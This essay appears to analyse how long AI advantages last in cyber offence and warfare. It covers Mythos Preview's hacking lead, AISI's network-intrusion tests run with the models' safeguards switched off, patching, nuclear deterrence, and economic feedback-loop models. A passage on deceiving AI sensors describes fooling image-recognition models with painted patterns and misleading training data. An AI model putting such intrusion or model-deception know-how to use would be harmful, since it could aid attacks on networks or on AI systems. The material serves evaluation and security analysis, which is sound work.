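### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, or use it to make the program do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, a rough estimate with a 90% range of three to 13 months. At the old rate of progress, the best model would have reached that level in early November.

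Mythos Preview had a smaller lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, than over the trend. GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend on this index, so the gap between the two models was roughly four months of progress. Many people thought the gap was smaller. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and some of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

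The lead in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws just because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a code library that several AI tools had already searched, tried Mythos Preview and found one minor flaw. The model's main advantage may have been fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of work.

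### When the others caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

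According to AISI, GPT-5.5 was the second model in about a month to complete one of these simulations. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute placed the two models at a similar level.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It also put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months after Mythos Preview, anyone could therefore buy a model of this class, though not its full hacking ability.

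CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular, measures how often a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, and it allows a comparison over a longer period. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies are comparable. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its newer GPT-6 Astra. Unless Irregular changed the test over the summer, OpenAI was clearly ahead within about five months.

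Chinese open-weight models took longer. In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The number of completions is weak evidence of a gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average step reached is a better guide, and it puts Kimi K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

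The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The score gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 cases, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81%

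Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. The score would have been 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed hacking material from the training data. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7%.

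The 81% isn't comparable with the American models' 76.2% on ExploitBench because the tests are too different. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but fully solved none of ExploitBench's, so Moonshot's test must be easier or its conditions more generous. Moonshot gives the model a short hint and three attempts at each task (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The test is good evidence that Moonshot's models improved greatly in three months, but not that they matched Mythos Preview. Moonshot itself says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

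| What counts as the end of the lead | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A second model completes an AISI network simulation (GPT-5.5) | About the end of April | 3 to 4 weeks |
| An open-weight model completes The Last Ones once (Kimi K3) | July | 3 to 4 months |
| A rival scores twice as high on a shared test (GPT-6 Astra) | September | About 5 months |
| An open-weight model equals Mythos Preview | Unknown | About 7 months if Kimi K3.1 Pro does, otherwise longer |

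Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast in April that open-weight models would take 12 to 18 months to reach this level, or until between April and October 2027. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that such models were four to seven months behind, but warned that this did not predict how soon they would match the jump in April. If they took seven months, they would match it in November 2026, and Clark's forecast would be much too long. Clark could still be right if Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind Mythos Preview, but another five months or more seems rather long given Moonshot's recent progress.

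How long the lead lasted also depends on whether it is measured for the company or the country. Anthropic lost its lead to OpenAI, another American company, so the US lead over China lasted longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The national lead matters more for military competition, provided the government can use the models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this access isn't guaranteed.

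### The hardest test so far

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much better protected network than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's builders did not plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that they spent five months on it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

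| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still do this about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored about the same as Mythos Preview on Irregular's test, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Mythos Preview would probably have failed too, which suggests that it fell behind quickly. The institute had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show how far ahead OpenAI was.

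Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If the whole field advanced at that rate, the best model in the world in April could handle tasks only about a third as long as those the best model could handle in December.

OpenAI's models had some help in the test. The institute switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours.

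### Patching as the counter

Defenders can counter a better hacking tool by repairing, or patching, the flaws it uses. A patch works against every attacker, whichever AI model they have. An army needs another jammer for every trench, but a patch, once written, can be copied for free, though each user has to install it.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to do this. By early June about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. OpenAI gave vetted experts early access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Software makers issued patches at record rates. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most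 of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

Finding flaws can still be much faster than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, though some repairs may not have reached the list. A model can produce reports around the clock, but someone has to check each one and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Large companies can hire people for this, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software those companies depend on.

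A more lasting remedy is to prove mathematically that a program is secure, with another program checking every step of the proof. A proof can rule out a whole type of flaw for every input it covers, while testing can only show that a program behaved well on the inputs someone tried. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October Anthropic announced that Claude had written them for 123 open-source libraries. Proofs cover only the properties someone thought to specify, and they don't protect a company that has left a password exposed.

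Old weaknesses like exposed passwords seem to matter more to attackers than new flaws. On 3 November the NCSC warned of a steep rise in attacks but acknowledged that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements can both be true because the AI-assisted attacks used no new weaknesses. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

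NCSC official Dave Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). One likely reason is that mistakes harm defenders more. A hospital, for example, can't let a program change its systems at night if a bad change might stop them working in the morning. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). Following this advice would be a big change for many organisations.

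### From breaking in to disabling a state

Mythos Preview and its rivals are general-purpose models that are also very good at hacking. The British institute thinks this skill is increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and in working without supervision. Moonshot's experience supports this, since removing the hacking material lowered its model's performance by less than ten percentage points. A rival can therefore erase a lead in hacking without trying to, by building a better general model. A lead in a narrow tool, such as software trained on secret radar data, might last longer because commercial progress would help rivals less.

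It is also unclear how much military value the lead had while it lasted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that states have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. Sulmeyer says this is because attackers have trouble predicting what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI mainly to ease the shortage of experts, which he considers the greatest limit so far, and so to make strategic attacks more feasible.

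The Zero Energy results fit this argument well. If a model can break into a protected network for $168, a state no longer needs a team of specialists for every target. But the test provides little evidence that attackers can predict the effects of their operations. After breaking into an electricity company's network, an attacker still has to cut off the power and keep it off while engineers work to restore it. Disabling a country would also require many operations to work at about the same time. If a plan depends on twenty independent operations and each has a 90% chance of success, all twenty will succeed only 12% of the time. Cheap AI agents could improve those odds by attacking more targets than the plan requires, though even this may not amount to a disarming strike.

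The NCSC is more worried than this reasoning might suggest, and warns in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By Sulmeyer's standard, even those attacks would be strategic only if their effects were broad and lasting.

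## Whether speed makes AI advantages harder to counter

GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours to break into a network that had taken five months to build. If AI can attack much faster than people can respond, an opponent might lose before it can counter, copy or circumvent the advantage. Earlier weapons would then be a poor guide, because most of the opponents who faced them survived long enough to adapt.

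### A lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of this argument in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, compares the first state to have superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with the American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991. The coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

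Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the lead over Iraq. If AI also improves itself very quickly, he thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The Gulf War comparison supports the claim about years better than the claim about months. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress, but a three-month lead would equal only two and a half. By Biddle's count, two and a half years is about the average technology gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992, and technology was a poor predictor of who won those wars. For the shorter lead, Aschenbrenner argues instead that a few months might separate AI that roughly matches people from AI that greatly surpasses them,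 and that the better AI might shut down an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone has built a new weapon.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND call this kind of sudden, decisive capability a "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that it might be a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. The victim would still have its missiles, including any nuclear ones. Mitre was not forecasting such an attack, and he said in the same testimony that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than discovering it first.

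### Weisiger's reply

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the advantages from AGI would be real but limited. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If his argument holds for AGI, it should hold even more strongly for narrow tools.

He starts from the fact that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often guess wrong. James Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If a general picks the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Speed matters after that, because a defender who sees the attack within minutes and can redirect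 drones at once has less need to predict it. Randomising requires several good options. In Lohn's game, randomising removed two thirds of dynamite's value, but it didn't help against dynamite that beats everything.

Weisiger then argues that attackers will still take heavy losses breaking through prepared defences. Troops who spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time leave an attacker no easy way through, even if an AI finds the best route. This depends on hiding, and Weisiger accepts that it might no longer be true if AI could reveal where troops are. Fearon expects better targeting to favour the defender even then, since attackers have to cross open ground. That is convincing if both sides have the AI, but if only the attacker has it, the attacker can destroy the defenders from a distance and then advance.

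Equipment also has to be replaced. An effective weapon becomes the opponent's main target, so a force that relies on AI-controlled drones would need a constant supply of new ones. Its factories would then limit how fast it could win. The war in Ukraine fits this argument well. It is weaker for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and for wars short enough to fight from existing stocks. Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build weapons by the million, but someone would first have to build the robots and their factories.

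Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try to disarm a nuclear state, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and even one that gets through could do intolerable damage.

Finally, military victory does not by itself secure political aims. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would help, since people who suspected it would probably resist harder. He adds that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win everyday disputes, as the American monopoly did not from 1945 to 1949. But this limits only what the winner can do with a defeated country, since destroying a rival's army or data centres does not require its people to cooperate.

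If AI could find hidden nuclear forces, the nuclear argument would fail, and all the others except the argument about political aims would weaken. A system that can find a missile truck under a net can probably find a tank there too. Moving the trucks at random would not help if the attacker could see where they went, and an attacker whose strike lasted less than an hour would not need replacement equipment.

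### Finding every nuclear weapon

Aschenbrenner believes that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on land. But an attacker would have to find nearly all of these forces at once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained why that is difficult. Radar barely works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, Russian and Chinese missile trucks hide in tunnels and under bridges, and can move at night or under cloud.

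Suppose a country has 10 such submarines and 100 missile trucks, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.99¹¹⁰, or 33%, chance of destroying them all. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. In reality the failures would probably be linked, since one unnoticed trick could save many trucks at once.

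Nobody can rehearse such a strike, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain.

The Cold War had a partial window of this kind. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

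AI Frontiers makes the opposing case on cost, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering work behind missiles and satellites and make them about ten times cheaper. In its example, defence is hopeless when a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but becomes the better investment if the interceptor costs $100,000. That would require a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and cheap decoys would then give the missile the advantage again.

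The plan also requires radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals would see most of this coming years ahead, so they would have time to respond, though they might not have the money.

Some responses are fairly simple. Trucks can drive under netting, and a submarine's defenders can play recordings of its noise elsewhere in the sea. Fearon suggests a state could even hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

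Other responses would make accidental nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, mention letting more people order a launch and using "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps telling them not to. Deterrence could therefore survive but become much more dangerous.

Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would credibly risk nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib think that if America lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. A narrow lead could be very important in a limited war like that, so it matters how long the lead would last if both sides used AI to speed up.

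### How often to release a new system

The following model is only an illustration. Each new system starts with the same edge over the opponent, and the opponent's countermeasures halve that edge every six weeks. When the leader releases a replacement, the edge returns to its full size. If T is the time between releases and h is the time in which the edge halves, the average share of the edge that the leader keeps is

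(1 − 2^(−T/h)) ÷ (0.693 × T/h).

| Leader releases a system every | Opponent halves the edge every | Average edge kept |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 52% |
| 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 85% |
| 1.3 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 52% |
| 1.3 weeks | 6 weeks | 93% |
| 13 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 7% |

The leader gains a lot by releasing a system every three weeks instead of every 13. But if both sides become ten times faster, as in the third row, the average returns to 52%. Only relative speed matters, because the formula depends only on the ratio of T to h. The leader keeps 93% if AI speeds up only the leader, and 7% if it speeds up only the opponent.

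A side that uses AI only to write code faster may gain little if it still needs months to test equipment and train crews. In Ukraine, where Bendett estimated cycles of two weeks to three months, both sides sped up and neither gained a decisive edge from drones.

The model assumes that the leader can keep inventing systems as good as the last one and that each release is free. It also leaves out the possibility that one success makes the next easier, which would let a lead compound.

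### Windows too short to use

A temporary AI advantage is decisive only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to achieve its aim. Even a large average lead does not win a war if each advantage ends before the leader can exploit it.

| Advantage | Window | Time needed | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-blinding foil, 1943 | About 5 weeks | 21 months until Germany surrendered | No |
| American atomic monopoly | 4 years | About 6 years to build the 400 bombs planners wanted | No |
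| Azerbaijan's drones, 2020 | At least 44 days | 44 days | Yes, with infantry |

The atomic monopoly lasted far longer than Azerbaijan's advantage, but Azerbaijan wanted one region and had an army ready to take it. Armenia had no time to build better air defences.

In the model, a new system keeps at least half its edge for six weeks, but for only about four days if both sides speed up tenfold. Six weeks was long enough for the whole Gulf War of 1991, including the bombing. AI can shorten the design of a weapon, but it can't make tanks drive ten times faster or ships cross an ocean in a day. If development speeds up more than armies do, each period of advantage becomes less useful for taking territory.

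A missile strike or a cyberattack takes minutes or hours, so a very brief advantage could be enough to carry one out. But the damage also has to last. Fearon expects that an attack on an opponent's command networks would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would need to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government. A weapon with temporary effects gives other forces time to act, but those forces have to be in position already.

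A state can improve its chances by keeping the weapon secret until those forces are ready, since the window opens only when the weapon is first used. A hacking tool is hard to hold back, though, because the target may happen to fix the flaws it depends on.

Fear of a wonder weapon could cause a war even if the weapon would not work, since a state might attack a rival that it expected to have one soon. Horowitz told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he considers this unlikely, because a government would have to be almost certain that it could not catch up quickly and probably also that its nuclear deterrent would stop working. If it had any doubt, waiting would look safer than attacking a nuclear power.

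### Numbers against quality

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (RAND, January 2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues consider how AI might affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber offence and defence.

The Lanchester equations, which date from the First World War and are named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, relate the quantity and quality of forces to their losses. In these equations, each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how lethal each one is. A side's strength is then its units' lethality multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

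Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 in 1945, but three times as many P-51s would have matched it, since 9 × 1² = 1 × 3². ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* applies the same ratio to 300 superb fighters and 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 surviving.

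RAND estimates that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that price, 950 robotic fighters cost as much as 202 crewed ones. A crewed fighter would have to be more than about 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a robotic one to be the better purchase.

However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy. If the fight breaks up into duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The fighters then have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. The drones also have to reach the battle, and cheap aircraft often have short ranges.

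If RAND is right about mass, a fast software lead matters less than it seems, because better software mainly improves the quality of weapons and producing more of them takes factories.

The researchers expect commanders to still set goals and let units choose how to reach them, rather than one AI general directing everything or swarms deciding everything for themselves. According to ScienceBlog, they reason that the main limit is information rather than intelligence, since a unit at the front knows things its headquarters doesn't, and vice versa.

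The outlook for cyber defence seems fairly good, because AI could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws, which would leave attackers less to exploit. The AI that guards a network would be a target itself, though, and an attacker who took control of it could gain access to everything it protects.

### Deceiving AI sensors

The RAND researchers think AI could help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is looking, though many people expect it to favour the side that is looking because it can search far more images than human analysts can. The researchers describe "fog-of-war machines", software that would plan deception across a whole force. It would move decoys, send false radio traffic, time real movements for gaps between satellite passes, and sometimes reveal a real unit to confuse the enemy further. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) had already asked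 whether deception might be AI's "killer app".

Decoys work even against a good detector. Suppose an army has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and the enemy's AI correctly identifies 95% of the launchers but mistakes 20% of the decoys for real ones. It flags 95 launchers and 180 decoys as targets, so only 35% of its targets are real. The enemy has to fire almost three missiles for each launcher it hits, and five launchers go undetected.

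The researchers also give a mathematical reason. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning one for which no known method is always fast. Approximate methods often solve practical cases well enough, so this obstacle is weaker than it sounds. Their stronger point is that no AI can analyse information it does not have. A hider who controls what the sensors detect can exploit this limit however clever the finder is.

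AI vision also makes mistakes that people would not. In 2021 the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* called AI excellent at finding objects in cluttered scenes but easy to fool. An image-recognition model relies on patterns that a person may not notice, so a painted pattern can make it misread a vehicle that any soldier would recognise. If the model is based on one that anyone can download, the opponent can test these painted patterns in advance. Winter-Levy mentions a slower method, in which a state alters its own missile tests so that rivals train their AI on misleading data.

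There is little combat evidence that decoys fool AI. The Serbian decoys of 1999 fooled human pilots, and there is no sign that Iran deceived Maven's image recognition in 2026. Newer systems can also compare camera images with radar and heat readings, so a plywood tank is less convincing than it was. But a decoy with a small heater and a radar reflector still costs far less than a tank, and the attacker has to spend time or a missile on it.

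## Whether AI advantages reinforce themselves

A better missile does little to help engineers design the next one. Some researchers think AI is different because a country that leads in AI could use it to advance faster than rivals can copy what it already has, so its lead would widen by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, writes in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence is "not just any other technology" like stealth or hypersonic missiles.

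### Three loops

In the research loop, AI speeds up AI research. A model that can write code and run experiments helps its developers build a better model, which then does the same work faster.

The data loop starts when people use an AI system and it encounters cases its developers did not foresee. If the developers record these cases and train the next version on them, the system improves and more people use it.

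In the income loop, customers pay for a good model, and the company spends that money on chips and data centres to train a better one.

Missiles have weak versions of the data and income loops, since test flights produce data and exports bring in money, but missiles can't be used to design better missiles.

Rivals copy, buy, steal and reinvent technology, which counteracts the feedback loops that could widen an AI lead. RAND notes in a plain-language summary of its research that commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. For AI to be an exception, at least one loop has to widen the lead faster than rivals close it.

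### A minimal model

Suppose the leader's AI is better than the follower's by some gap. Feedback from the loops makes the gap grow at a rate f, and diffusion makes it shrink at a rate d. After t years, the gap is

initial gap × e^((f − d)t).

The table shows what happens to a gap that starts at 100 points.

| Feedback per year | Diffusion per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
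|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 82 | 37 | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 40% | 122 | 272 | 739 |

In the first row the gap halves about every 3.5 years, and in the last row it doubles in the same time. Whatever its initial size, the gap shrinks if diffusion is faster than feedback and grows if it is slower.

The model treats both rates as constant, but they will probably change. For example, a loop can run out of useful data, or a government can tighten export controls. The model also combines the three loops into one number, although they can strengthen each other.

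### RAND's model of two economies

The economist Tobias Sytsma built a fuller model for RAND, published in February 2026 as *Decisive Economic Advantage*. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. These gaps, together with investment in other capital, determine how much richer the leader becomes.

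Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. In the simplest version of the model, where hardware is plentiful, suppose the quality gap and the usage gap would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. Both gaps still widen if the effect of the quality gap on the usage gap, multiplied by the effect of the usage gap on the quality gap, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

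If each gap adds to the other at 10% a year, the product is only 0.01, and two equal gaps shrink at 20 − 10 = 10% a year, halving in about seven years. If each adds to the other at 30% a year, the product is 0.09, and the gaps grow at 10% a year, doubling in about seven years. A lead can therefore widen even though neither gap would last by itself.

The model therefore has two regimes, one in which early leads fade and one in which they compound. The research loop alone can move the model into the second regime if AI improves AI faster than the improvements spread. The data and income loops together can do the same without self-improving AI. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but if the leader spends its extra income on hardware, the shortage becomes a barrier that the poorer follower can't overcome.

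Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. About 21% of the runs converged, and about half produced an income gap of at least 100 to 1 within twenty years. Varying the initial head start from three months to two years hardly changed how many runs converged. It mainly affected how extreme the gap became in the runs that diverged.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The quality gap could grow or shrink on its own at any rate from −30% to +50% a year, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the runs assumed a research loop faster than diffusion. In the model, all of those runs diverge. Around 78% of them reached the 100-to-1 gap, compared with about 5% of the other runs. The results depend mostly on whether AI can outpace diffusion by improving itself, which is an input to the model.

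The follower does best by acting early. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. The strongest version, begun when the leader was already five times richer, prevented a 100-to-1 gap in 93% of the relevant runs without a self-improving research loop, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised that 12% to about 25%. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI was much less effective.

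It is unclear whether a real follower could do this. The United States leads in AI and, with its allies, controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so China can't easily deny them to American companies. China has more influence over rare earth minerals, but restricting them would be a narrower form of pressure.

The model covers economies, not wars, and RAND says that an economic advantage of this kind does not mean the leader can coerce others. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and always does what its operators want, and it leaves out alliances. Even with a self-improving research loop, the runs that reached a 100-to-1 gap took about ten years on average to get there, so a follower with nuclear weapons would have a long time to react.

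### Which loops a narrow tool has

| System | Research loop | Data loop | Income loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | None | Weak, from tests | Weak, from exports |
| Target-recognition software | None | Strong during a war | Weak |
| General model used for hacking | Possible, through its programming skill | Strong | Strong |
| AI confined to AI research | Strong, if it works | Strong | Indirect |

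A target-recognition program improves when its developers get more pictures of tanks. It can't design a better recognition program, so its lead has to come from other sources, such as those extra pictures.

Narrow AI can still produce a big jump without a self-reinforcing loop. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. AlphaFold reached a level that researchers would not have reached until the 2070s at that rate, but it did not go on to design its own successor.

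People disagree about whether a system that only does AI research is still narrow. It has one job, and an organisation could keep it from doing anything else. But the job involves programming, mathematics, planning experiments and judging results, and a system that does all of these well is probably close to a general-purpose model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) focuses on general AI but allows that more specific abilities might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate, because it could lead to all the others.

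A lead in general AI could also produce a series of narrow leads. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, think AI will help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as codebreaking or the design of explosive charges. They estimate that a small team of experts might need a million dollars to produce each promising new idea in codebreaking, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. Most of those algorithms would be useless, but a country needs only one that works.

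### Ukraine's combat data

Ukraine is the best place to look for a data loop in a narrow military tool, where using the tool produces data that improves it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train their AI on its combat data.

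A drone films a howitzer under a camouflage net, and a person marks the howitzer in the video. Developers add the marked image to the training data, and the next version of the software finds similar howitzers more reliably. Crews then use the software more often and bring back more video, which developers can use to improve it again.

This loop should help most at the beginning. OCHI took almost three years to collect its first two million hours. At the same average pace, it would need almost three more years to double the collection and nearly six more to double it again. If the software missed 20% of targets and each doubling of the data removed a fifth of the misses, the miss rate would fall to 16% after the first doubling and 12.8% after the second, almost twelve years after OCHI began collecting. Ukraine now flies more drones, so the collection may grow faster than this, but it would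 have to keep growing by the same percentage each year for the software to keep improving at the same rate.

Combat data also goes out of date. When Ukraine fitted many drones with thermal cameras in late 2025, its years of daylight video were probably of limited use for training software to recognise heat patterns. Ukraine also needs new training examples if Russia changes its camouflage or sends soldiers on foot instead of in vehicles.

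Russia films the same battlefield with its own drones, which limits Ukraine's data advantage over it. Ukraine has a larger one over countries that are not at war, such as China, which has no comparable data from its own forces.

Sharing the data reduces Ukraine's lead over its allies, but Ukraine can still benefit if they send back better software. Sharing could also give those allies an edge over China. However, each additional company with access is another place from which a rival could steal the data. In terms of the minimal model, Ukraine is accepting faster diffusion to its allies in the hope of stronger feedback against Russia.

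### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides the most detailed evidence on the research loop. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that delivers models to users (25%).

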